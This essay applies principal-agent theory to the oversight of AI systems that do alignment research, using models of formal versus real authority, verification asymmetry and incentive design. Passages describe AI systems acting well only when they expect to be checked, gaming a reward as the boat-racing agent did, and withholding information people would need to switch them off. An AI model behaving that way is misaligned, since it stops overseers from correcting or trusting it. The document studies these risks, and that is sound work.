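# Directing expert work one cannot personally evaluate, and what changes when the experts are AI researchers

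## Directing work one cannot judge: the problem and its terms

People often direct experts whose work they cannot properly judge. Legislators fund cancer research but could not follow most of the resulting papers, and company directors approve designs on the word of their engineers. In *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, the political scientist Guston (1996) asked how nonscientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided. Guston called this the problem of delegation and took it to be the whole problem of science policy. Some AI systems now propose research ideas, run the experiments and report the results with little human help, and the people who direct these AI researchers face the same question.

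### The vocabulary of delegation

Guston took the terms from principal-agent theory in economics. The principal is the person or organization that hands over a task and wants it done to serve their own ends. The agent is the person, firm or AI system that does the task and knows more about it than the principal. When a homeowner hires a roofer to fix a leak, the homeowner is the principal and the roofer is the agent.

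The gap in knowledge causes two problems. Adverse selection arises before the choice, when the principal cannot tell good agents from bad ones. Moral hazard arises afterwards, when the principal cannot see how well or how honestly the chosen agent works. Both terms come from insurance, and *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), Guston's essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, explains them with textbook examples. Adverse selection occurs in health insurance because the people most eager to buy it tend to be those most likely to need it, and they know their own health better than the insurer does. Fire insurance creates moral hazard by giving the owner of a building a reason to burn it down. Insurers respond with medical examinations and fire investigators, and they charge less to customers who avoid smoking or install sprinklers.

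Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example. A mechanic replaces the gearbox and the car runs, but the driver never learns whether a new seal would have been enough.

Publicly funded research has all these problems to some degree. According to Guston, for decades after the Second World War the US government hardly tried to deal with moral hazard. It trusted scientists to police their own honesty and assumed that basic research would turn into useful products more or less automatically. That trust broke down in the late 1970s and the 1980s. After a run of misconduct cases, Congress required institutions that applied for research money to have procedures for handling allegations, and the National Institutes of Health later set up an office to oversee the investigations. Laws passed between 1980 and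 1986 moved patent rights from the government to universities and researchers, so that they would gain from bringing results to market. Guston interprets these changes as the monitoring and incentives that principal-agent theory prescribes. They solve only part of the problem, because an official can't learn from a fraud investigation or a patent count whether an honest, unpatentable piece of physics was any good.

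### Three kinds of ignorance

A principal who "lacks expertise" may lack quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

Some principals cannot do the work themselves but can check the result. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code but can quickly be checked to see whether it works. Being unable to write the code causes the principal little trouble. The principal can define in advance what counts as working and pay when the site passes, as the sponsor of a prize does.

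Other principals know what they want but cannot tell whether they have got it. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives an example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). A developer hires a contractor to write part of an app and gets back a lot of C code. Using the app will not reveal whether the code has security holes. Software for proving code correct exists, but the developer would have to state the requirements formally, which Wentworth thinks is at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof. Paying only on delivery does not help, because the developer cannot tell whether the delivered code is secure. The developer needs an independent reviewer, such as a security firm with no stake in the contractor's fee, or good grounds for trusting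 the contractor.

A principal may also not know what to ask for. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comic video in which a client orders seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. A flat sheet has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions. An independent inspector would not help this client, because no drawing could pass, and a prize would go unclaimed or to someone who cheated. The client has to learn a little geometry, or talk to someone patient who knows some, before placing the order.

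Research can present all of these problems at once, and solving one does not solve the others. An official who commissions a study of whether an AI system is safe may be unable to run the experiments, unable to spot flaws in them, and unsure which experiments bear on safety.

### Judging the work and judging its source

A principal who cannot judge a piece of work can still look at where it came from. Output evaluation means judging the work itself, while process evaluation means judging who or what produced it, and how. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, illustrates the difference with a textbook on string theory. Working through the chapters and trying to understand the claims is output evaluation. Process evaluation includes looking into the professors' reputations and the peer review behind the book, which a reader who knows no physics can at least attempt.

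In practice people mix them, and the value of each depends on the other. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a detailed, coherent alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be capable of inventing one so good. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect had superhuman powers of invention. Similarly, an employer's code review may catch every honest slip and still miss a bug that a programmer has hidden on purpose, so it suffices only if the employer also has reason to think that nobody is hiding bugs. How much checking is enough therefore depends on what the principal already knows about the agent. Employers often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do the job well. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, in which case the inspection of their output has to be better to compensate.

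In much process evaluation, the principal observes how an agent does on tasks that people can check and extrapolates to tasks that they cannot. Carlsmith suggests doing this deliberately with AI by training a system on easy physics problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still mark, and treating the result as evidence about its performance on problems too hard for anyone to mark. The inference fails if the system is manipulating the evidence, for instance by behaving well only when it expects to be checked.

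### The ignorant client

Wentworth argues that directing experts without having expertise oneself fails by default, whether the expert is a person or a machine. He is criticizing the popular plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Most proposals of this sort try to make the AI a better or more honest expert, which Wentworth thinks is the wrong focus because the main bottleneck is the client.

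First, the client misreads the expert. Wentworth's example involves GPT-3, an early language model that continued whatever text it received. Somebody asks the model whether we will be happy with the outcomes if we take the action it just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and that its answer deserves trust. Nobody has lied, but the answer has no bearing on whether anyone will be happy. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and offers it as a crude stand-in for subtler ones. A better interface could prevent some misreadings, but its designer would need expertise to know which ones to expect.

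Wentworth adds that the video understates the client's problem, because it begins with a competent and well-meaning expert already in the room. A client this ignorant is at least as likely to have hired somebody equally clueless, or somebody who knows about the problems and hides them. Wentworth takes this point from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham (2004), in *Great Hackers*, calls it the "design paradox". Managers without taste cannot make their company's products beautiful by hiring a great designer, because they cannot recognise one. They lack the taste to judge a portfolio, and awards and past jobs depend more on fashion and schmoozing than on ability. Graham blames this for the ugliness of American cars, and advises people who cannot program but have to manage programmers to "give up". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a closely related problem in philosophy, which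 is how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe.

With an AI system, the client chooses which behaviour to train or prompt. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of the models' answers. If the raters cannot tell expert thinking about alignment from a fluent imitation, they will reward both.

Graham's essay, however, supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wentworth draws from it. Graham concedes that even good programmers cannot recognise each other until they have worked together, and recalls taking a future friend and star programmer for "a complete idiot" at their first meeting. The difficulty also varies by field. A hundred-metre race shows who is fastest in ten seconds, and mathematicians broadly agree on what makes a good solution. Graham's model manager is Steve Jobs, whom he credits with the ability to judge designs, rather than to produce them,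 describing him as a person of taste and high standards and the product's most demanding user.

The last problem is that the client never learns of the failure. If failures were visible, the client could get past the first two problems by firing people and trying again. But the client may learn little even from a visible failure. Wentworth describes an expensive one-off product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. When it launches and fails, the worker who built the backup yellow connector cannot say, even in hindsight, whether that part was at fault, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

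*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the newest version of this argument. It assumes that the AI researchers have no hidden aims and do not deliberately sabotage the work. Some research tasks are "crisp", meaning that success has a clear test, and others are "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, meaning that people systematically misjudge the results. Deciding what a laboratory experiment implies about a future AI system is one such task, and errors in it get past reviewers without anyone intending it. Science has corrected bad judgements through iteration. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. But an AI developer that wrongly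 concludes that a new system is safe may deploy it before anything exposes the mistake.

Wentworth proposes that the client become something of an expert, and holds that even partial knowledge helps. On this view, a boss who had thought about ways AI could go wrong other than deception would be more likely to catch the GPT-3 mistake, though far from certain to.

### When checking is easier than producing

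The usual reply is that people can check work they could never have produced. Checking a finished Sudoku takes far less time than solving one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, writes that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. A review posted beneath Wentworth's 2023 essay argues that if understanding a good idea were as hard as inventing it, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and somebody who solved alignment could not convince most of the people who matter.

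All this seems right, but judging work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the principal. Judging a refrigerator is easier than building one, but a shopper can still buy a bad one. Wentworth suspects that most household goods have flaws that their owners would gladly have paid to avoid, and that these flaws persist because buyers do not know to look for them. Readers objected that they can tell that a chair holds them and that a pepper grinder grinds. Wentworth answers that the properties people can check seldom include all the ones they need, and that one property is enough to block delegation if the principal cannot do without it and cannot check it.

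The reply therefore holds only under certain conditions. The properties that matter have to be visible to the checker. It helps a great deal if the checker only has to confirm a flaw that someone else has found, because "there is a bug on this line" is far easier to settle than "there are no bugs". In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will. A principal can avoid some of these problems by sending back unclear work and asking for a version that is plainly correct, but this loses any good work that comes only in a difficult form. The principal must also be able to tolerate a few misses, as a journal can when later researchers will test what it prints. And the agent must not have learned what the checker overlooks. This last condition is the difficult one for AI because,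 as Bowkis and colleagues point out, training on human approval selects for work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Research fields differ in how far they meet these conditions. Carlsmith sorts them by how people evaluate the work. In some, people check whether a measured number has gone up. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics constrain people's judgement. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the far future, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Recent results fit this ordering. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success by AI researchers against ten alignment failures, all of which public benchmarks or automated audits could measure,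 and warns that the result may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Choosing what to research is much harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals and estimated how often they would agree on the better of two. The estimate was 53% before any discussion, barely above chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers talked in pairs, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. Agreement reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and the best AI model matched the researchers' choices on 60% of those. Even when the researchers agreed, they may not have been right, since the benchmark does not measure which proposals would have succeeded. On questions like these, outsiders lack the expertise to judge for themselves and also cannot get a firm verdict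 from experts.

Researchers can test how far assistance can improve a non-specialist's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot. The specialist supplies the right answer, and the experimenters measure how much closer a given method of assistance brings the non-specialist to that answer. Carlsmith suggests a version in which physicists from outside string theory use AI systems to reproduce recent string theory results that the systems have never seen.

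Principals have kept some control over experts in other ways. They reserve the right to decide, and they pay for results that an outsider can check. They consult other experts or hire technical staff of their own. They give engineers ways to disagree with their managers, ask analysts to state how confident they are, and have experts argue against each other. They also rely on reputation, legal liability and the threat of dismissal. These methods all developed around human experts, who work at human speed and cannot be copied.

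## The right to decide and actual control

Most principals keep the right to make the final decision. A research director can refuse any proposal and a board can reject any plan from its chief executive, yet both approve most of what reaches them. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model why this happens in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below. At each step, the person with the right to decide knows less than the person making the proposal.

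### Who learns what, and who chooses

A principal and an agent can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first. Each brings the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as new skills, perks or a better career. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. For each party, at least one project is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

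The principal and the agent then both investigate. The agent has probability e of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the principal, with probability E. Each chooses how hard to look, and the effort required rises more and more steeply as the probability approaches certainty. The agent recommends its preferred project if it has learned the payoffs, and otherwise makes no recommendation.

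The principal makes the final choice. If the principal's own investigation succeeded, the principal picks the most profitable project and ignores the agent's recommendation. If it failed, the principal approves whatever the agent proposed.

To see why, let B be the profit from the principal's favourite project. The agent's favourite brings the principal αB on average, where α measures congruence, or how well the agent's preference serves the principal. Aghion and Tirole assume that α is above 0 and at most 1. If α is 0.6, an uninformed principal can expect 60% of B by approving the agent's proposal and nothing by refusing it, while picking a project at random risks a disaster. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both parties have the same favourite, and the agent's favourite earns the principal nothing when they differ.

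The principal's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases in which the principal is informed and takes B. The second covers those in which only the agent is informed and the principal approves. The last term, g(E), is the cost of the principal's investigation. The agent has real authority in the second set of cases, which have probability (1 − E)e.

Much can change even while the principal keeps the right to decide. For illustration, let B be 100, e be 0.9 and α be 0.6, and let the principal's chance of being informed fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

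| | E = 0.5 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and chooses | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Only the agent is informed, and in effect decides | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Neither is informed, and nothing goes ahead | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Principal's payoff before the cost of investigating | 77 | 56.3 |

The principal can veto every proposal in both columns. In the second, the agent gets its way in more than eight cases out of ten, and the principal loses about a quarter of the payoff. Whether the principal is worse off overall depends on g(E), because the principal also investigates much less.

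### How control passes to the agent

Overload is the most obvious cause. In the model, a principal with several subordinates divides a single supply of attention among them. Someone who could reach E = 0.5 with one agent reaches only E = 0.05 with each of ten, for the same total effort. Ten agents bring in 563 before costs, compared with 77 for one, so taking them on may be sensible, but the principal controls very little of what each one does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the related question of how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

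The US Patent Office offers unusually good evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time. By law, examiners must grant an application unless they can state a reason to reject it. Promotion cuts the time they get for each application. For artificial intelligence patents, it falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through such promotions, using 1.4 million applications. As their time fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify. Their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the extra grants were weaker.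 Some promotions also gave examiners more freedom to sign off their own work, but others changed only the hours, which helps to separate the effect of time from the effect of that freedom.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the agent's project would earn the principal 6 a week and the best project would earn 10. The principal can start the agent's project now or spend a week looking for something better. If the opportunity lasts ten weeks, searching pays as long as it has more than a one in six chance of success. If it lasts two weeks, searching earns less than starting now, even if the search is certain to succeed. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of thesis juries, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it arrives. An agent whose project would not survive scrutiny may therefore want to submit it late, although a wary principal can treat lateness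 as a warning.

Several superiors together can have less control over an agent than one would. When partners share the profit equally, a partner who investigates does all the work of that investigation but receives only a fraction of the gain, so each is tempted to leave investigating to the others. If their aims also differ, the agent may be able to play them off against each other. But several superiors can also have more control than one, because those who distrust one another may investigate and veto more.

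The US Congress seems to fit the first pattern. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Clinton, Lewis and Selin surveyed federal executives about who influences their agencies. According to Vanderbilt University's *restructuring congressional oversight* (2014), the survey reached nearly 2,000 executives in 128 agencies and bureaus, and Congress had less influence relative to the president where more committees oversaw an agency. A Vanderbilt policy brief counts 108 committees and subcommittees involved in homeland security. But the survey's measure of influence compares Congress with the president, so some of the influence Congress loses may go to the White House rather than to the agencies.

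Some principals give up control on purpose. A principal who deals with many agents over many years can build a reputation for overruling only those proposals that would do real damage. In a single encounter, nobody would believe a promise to show this restraint, because an informed principal gains by overruling. Over many encounters, the principal may gain more from agents who expect their work to be used.

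### What close checking costs

That reputation is valuable because of its effect on the agent's initiative in the model. An agent's research affects the outcome only when the principal has not learned the answer independently, so the agent's reward for looking is proportional to 1 − E. The agent therefore has less reason to investigate when the principal overrules more often.

The table left this out by holding e at 0.9. If the agent's cost rises with the square of effort, the agent's chance of being informed is proportional to 1 − E. Raising E from 0.05 to 0.5 then lowers that chance from 0.9 to about 0.47, and the principal's payoff before costs reaches 64 instead of the 77 it would reach with e fixed. Raising E only to 0.2 barely changes the payoff, from 56.3 to 56.4, because the agent's reduced effort offsets almost all of the gain from the principal being better informed.

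This only applies when the agent's job is to discover something. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and more checking makes people behave better. A research director who audits the raw data for fabrication is monitoring in this sense, but one who chooses the research topic again every month is competing with the staff, who may well stop thinking about what to study.

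Close control can also make subordinates keep quiet. Suppose the agent knows something that would make the principal's investigation easier. Passing it on raises the chance that the principal will learn enough to overrule. If the principal's favourite project would give the agent a fraction β of the benefit of the agent's own favourite, a subordinate gains by speaking up only when β is larger than e. With e at 0.9, the two would have to want nearly the same thing. An agent who cannot be overruled has no such worry, and in the basic model always gains from a better-informed principal. (Shading the advice that one does give is a separate problem.)

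A principal might therefore do better by handing over the right to decide. An informed agent then chooses freely, and the principal's knowledge matters only when the agent is uninformed. If neither changed their effort, the principal would lose only when both were informed and wanted different things. In the example, that loss is 18 when E is 0.5 and 1.8 when E is 0.05. With E at 0.05, the principal would come out ahead if having the right to decide raised the agent's chance of being informed from 0.9 to 0.94, but with E at 0.5, even a perfectly informed agent would not make up for the loss.

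Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should tend to delegate decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the agent, decisions where they can trust the agent, and novel decisions where they have no experience. Principals should keep the decisions they already know well.

People delegate less than the model predicts. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned the model into a laboratory game, played mostly by students in Zurich. One face-down card was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and 33 others were worthless. Players could make an effort to gain a chance of seeing all the cards. As predicted, informed principals always took their own card, and uninformed ones followed the agent's recommendation 94.1% of the time. In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card was worth 35 points to the principal and the principal's own was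 worth 40. A principal who wanted to maximise earnings should always have delegated in these versions, but principals did so in only 36% and 43% of rounds. Those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more than those who did not. People seem to have disliked being overruled for its own sake, since principals who had delegated and then been overruled were less likely to delegate again.

Players without authority also lost initiative, and by more than the model predicts. Across the versions of the game, between 30% and 50% of them made no effort at all, although a little effort would have left them better off. They included principals who had given up the right to choose, and the most common response among these principals was to stop looking. A principal who delegates and hopes to stay informed enough to monitor the result may therefore fail to do so.

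Field evidence also suggests that monitors can be the problem. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) report a field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that shifted authority over government purchases from monitors to procurement officers. Prices fell by 9% with no loss of quality, and they fell more where the monitor had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Officers given more autonomy spent more time on procurement, as expected from the model, but the extra time lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from taking authority away from obstructive monitors, and it may not occur where monitors do their job.

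### When the agent's favourite may do harm

Approving unread proposals makes sense only if α is positive. Suppose the same principal, with E at 0.05 and e at 0.9, has an agent whose favourite proposal earns 60 in 95 cases out of 100 and loses 2,000 in the other five. On average it loses 43, so α is −0.43. Approving everything now gives the principal an expected payoff of about −32, while refusing everything the principal has not personally understood gives 5, so an uninformed principal should refuse. With a 5% chance of harm and a normal gain of 60, approval is right only if the loss from harm is less than 1,140.

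These two agents can look identical for a long time. An agent that causes a disaster in 5% of its projects has a better than one in three chance of completing twenty projects without one. Approval based on a good record assumes that the record is long enough to include the failures that matter.

Refusing everything also rejects the 95 good projects, and Aghion and Tirole suggest some responses that lose less. If the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify, the principal can approve only proposals with proof that they are not harmful, without having to find out which project is best. But the agent's word alone is not enough, and for much research nobody can produce such proof. If the harmful options are known in advance, the principal can forbid them and allow the rest. The principal can also let the agent start without permission and stop the project later, with some loss,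 if it turns out badly. This preserves more of the agent's initiative than requiring prior approval, but it does not prevent harm that is immediate or irreversible.

The model's assumption about what the principal learns is just as demanding. The principal either sees every payoff correctly or knows that they know nothing. Wentworth's ignorant client misjudges the payoffs without realizing it, and so can veto good proposals and approve bad ones while believing both decisions are right.

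The list of projects is also fixed, but real agents often draw it up themselves. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that support managers' decisions. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off. For example, if the system leaves out a fourth option, a manager has still let it decide, even after studying the other three thoroughly and picking the best.

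### Whether AI researchers need a free hand

In the model, people lose initiative because effort is burdensome and they lose the reward when they are overruled. Neither reason obviously applies to an AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists and lawyers design incentives around human self-interest, which is arguably absent in AI agents. If a system searches the literature just as thoroughly whether or not anyone will follow its advice, its e does not depend on E.

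If so, much of the case for restraint disappears. Raising E from 0.05 to 0.2 gained the principal almost nothing with the human agent above, but with an agent whose effort stays at 0.9, it raises the payoff from 56.3 to 63.2. The principal should check as much as is worth the time, and has no reason to give up the right to overrule for the sake of motivation. Aghion and Tirole show that an organisation with human staff should always run somewhat overloaded, because staff believe a busy boss's promise not to interfere. With AI researchers, being too busy to check has no such benefit. Saving time is still a good reason to approve some work unread, but the principal can do that without giving up the veto.

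An agent that works hard regardless may still work towards the wrong thing. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that an AI doing its best can produce unexpected results, partly because people struggle to communicate their goals fully. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. The system was rewarded for points and scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. So α can be low, or negative, even in a system with no private interests in the human sense, which is why checking matters.

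Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue that any gap between the goal a system was given and the goal people intended creates a conflict of interest, which could make a sufficiently capable system behave strategically. They draw on Aghion and Tirole to suggest that such a system would respond to what it believes its overseers know. It might withhold information people would need to switch it off, much as the subordinate with a low β keeps quiet. They wonder whether a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of good alignment, since a misaligned system loses more by being corrected. But a system could ask often about harmless matters and never about the ones where it disagrees. If AI systems do withhold information this way, freedom from being overruled might make them more forthcoming, as it does for the independent human agent, but the principal would give up the veto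 over the systems most likely to misuse that freedom.

The people who check the work may instead be the ones who put in less effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's advice or work the problem out alone. Because thinking takes effort, a rational person may accept the advice even when their own answer would be more likely to be right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a worker who can find and fix an AI's errors or submit its output unchecked. It cites earlier work showing that, under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping such workers attentive grows rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, careful checking can improve at most a tenth of the results, but if it is wrong one time in a hundred, checking can improve at most a hundredth, so a bonus for correct results has to be ten times as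 large to reward the same care.

The principal's incentive to check weakens in the same way. In the worked example, with the agent's effort fixed, each extra percentage point on E is worth 0.46 to the principal. It is worth only 0.05 with an AI that always has a proposal and whose favourite is worth 95% of the best available. On those averages, the principal would be right to stop reading almost entirely. But the averages could be badly wrong if they come from a record that doesn't yet include any disasters, and a principal who has stopped reading would have trouble finding out.

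## Paying for results that an outsider can check

A principal who cannot follow the work can name an outcome that anyone could observe and pay only if it happens. This reduces both problems of delegation. The principal does not have to pick good agents beforehand, because bad ones earn nothing, or watch agents work, because those who do not try are unlikely to succeed. The principal does not even need to know what kind of expert will find the answer.

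### The longitude prize and the Moon landing

Sailors in the early eighteenth century could work out their latitude from the height of the sun, but had no reliable way to find their longitude at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000, a fortune at the time, for a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. One possibility was a clock that kept the time of the home port. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator could convert the difference between that clock and local time into degrees of longitude. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes, so on a six-week voyage the clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day.

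Members of Parliament could not have judged designs for such a clock, and they did not need to. Many experts expected the answer to come from astronomy, so a committee choosing whom to fund would probably have chosen astronomers. John Harrison, who came closest to winning, had trained as a carpenter.

Harrison's watch sailed to Jamaica in 1761 and kept time to within seconds, but even this simple test led to years of argument. The Board of Longitude, which administered the prize, objected that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough and that one good voyage might have been luck. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was off by about 39 seconds, less than a third of the error the rules allowed. The Board then wanted evidence that other craftsmen could make watches like it. The demand was partly justified, because the original terms called for a method "practicable and useful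 at sea", and a watch that only one man could build would not have helped many ships. Harrison received half the money after explaining the mechanism, and Parliament gave him most of the rest through a special grant in 1773, when he was 80.

In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Kennedy could not have judged a rocket engine, but in July 1969 anyone with a television could see that the mission had succeeded. No company could have spent eight years and some $25 billion in the hope of winning a prize, so NASA instead paid its contractors as they went and had its own engineers check their progress against intermediate milestones. Everybody knew the goal, but a layperson in 1965 could not have told whether a given contractor was going wrong.

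Outcomes of this kind are a good way to direct experts only when success is easy to verify and includes most of what the principal cares about. A single success may also reveal little about risk. Two crews had landed on the Moon and come home before an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970 and nearly killed its crew.

The principal must also be able to withstand failures. A bad clock on a trial voyage did the Navy little harm, because the crew could still navigate as they always had. An AI developer has no such fallback if releasing a system is the only way to find out whether it is safe.

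Capable people also have to respond to the offer. Harrison worked on the problem for about 40 years and lived partly on advances from the Board, so the prize alone might not have been enough. Sometimes something other than money attracts them. When OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, it announced that it would not claim the $1 million prize attached to the problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

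A principal whose goal is too vague or distant for a prize could try to divide it into parts that are easy to check. But somebody has to know which parts add up to the goal. A layperson who hires an expert to list the parts has the same problem again, because the layperson cannot judge the list.

### What strong incentives do to unmeasured work

The principal can often measure only some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When an agent has several tasks and only some are measurable, the principal may do better to weaken the rewards for the measurable ones, because strong rewards draw effort away from the rest.

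Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week running experiments and 20 hours checking them for mistakes. The principal can see the experiments but not the checking, and offers a bonus of b dollars for each hour of experiments. Each extra dollar leads the researcher to spend one more hour on experiments and, being more tired, half an hour less on checking. Experiments are worthless without checking and checking is worthless without experiments, so let the value of the week's work be the product of the two:

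(20 + b)(20 − b/2) = 400 + 10b − b²/2

| Bonus per hour | Hours of experiments | Hours of checking | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $10 | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| $20 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| $40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the researcher works longer and still does a fair amount of checking. At $20 the gain is gone, even before subtracting the bonus, and at $40 the work is worthless, although the number of experiments has tripled. A principal who looked only at the number of experiments would conclude that the largest bonus worked best.

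The example assumes that the two tasks compete for the same energy. When the hidden work produces the measured result, strong rewards for the result also encourage the hidden work. Harrison could not have met the Board's standard of accuracy without careful workmanship, so nobody had to inspect the workmanship separately. But the sea trial gave Harrison no reason to make the watch cheap or easy to copy, and those were the qualities the Board ended up arguing about.

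AI systems do not get tired, so the mechanism is different for them. A search for the highest score will accept any loss in an unmeasured quality for even a slight gain in score, without the professional pride that might restrain a person. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that, for AI as for people, concentrating on the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one.

### Gaps in the contract

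Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why nobody can write all the missing requirements into the contract. People fail to foresee some situations, find it too costly to draft terms for others, and leave out some terms because no court could verify whether the agent had kept them.

Human contracts work anyway because they rely on courts and shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. One day a vase is in the way, and the contract does not mention vases. The worker walks round it, expecting that if it breaks, the employer will deduct the damage or hire someone else next time, and other people will disapprove. The worker might also feel guilty about breaking it. If there is a dispute, a court can decide what the contract implied. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breakages will knock the vase over.

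Adding a penalty for broken vases would protect only vases. It might even be wrong, since the boxes could contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them, rather than systems that are given a fixed list of norms.

Predicting how people would want a job done has become much easier since 2018, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about how people ought to behave. Any current chatbot can explain why movers should not break vases. Whether a system will avoid breaking a vase when its score depends only on moving the boxes is a separate question, and experiments with AI researchers have produced some evidence on it.

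### AI researchers working towards a score

The AI company Anthropic has run two large experiments in which AI agents did alignment research with a numerical measure of success. In the first, from April 2026, the agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% using the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap.

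The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results without much direction. They made faster progress when each began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, but they performed worse in preliminary runs that imposed a fixed research workflow. Because the researchers could judge the results by a score, they could leave the choice of method to the agents.

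The 97% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so had many chances to fit their methods to the particular test. Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on mathematics and computer code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where it recovered about twice as much as the human-tuned methods. The second recovered 75% on mathematics and made performance on code worse.

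The one attempt to carry a method over to a production model failed. The method improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78% of the gap in the original task, which was not their best result, so their best method remains untested on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the fault lay in how they extracted the larger model's opinions, but they add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were found on.

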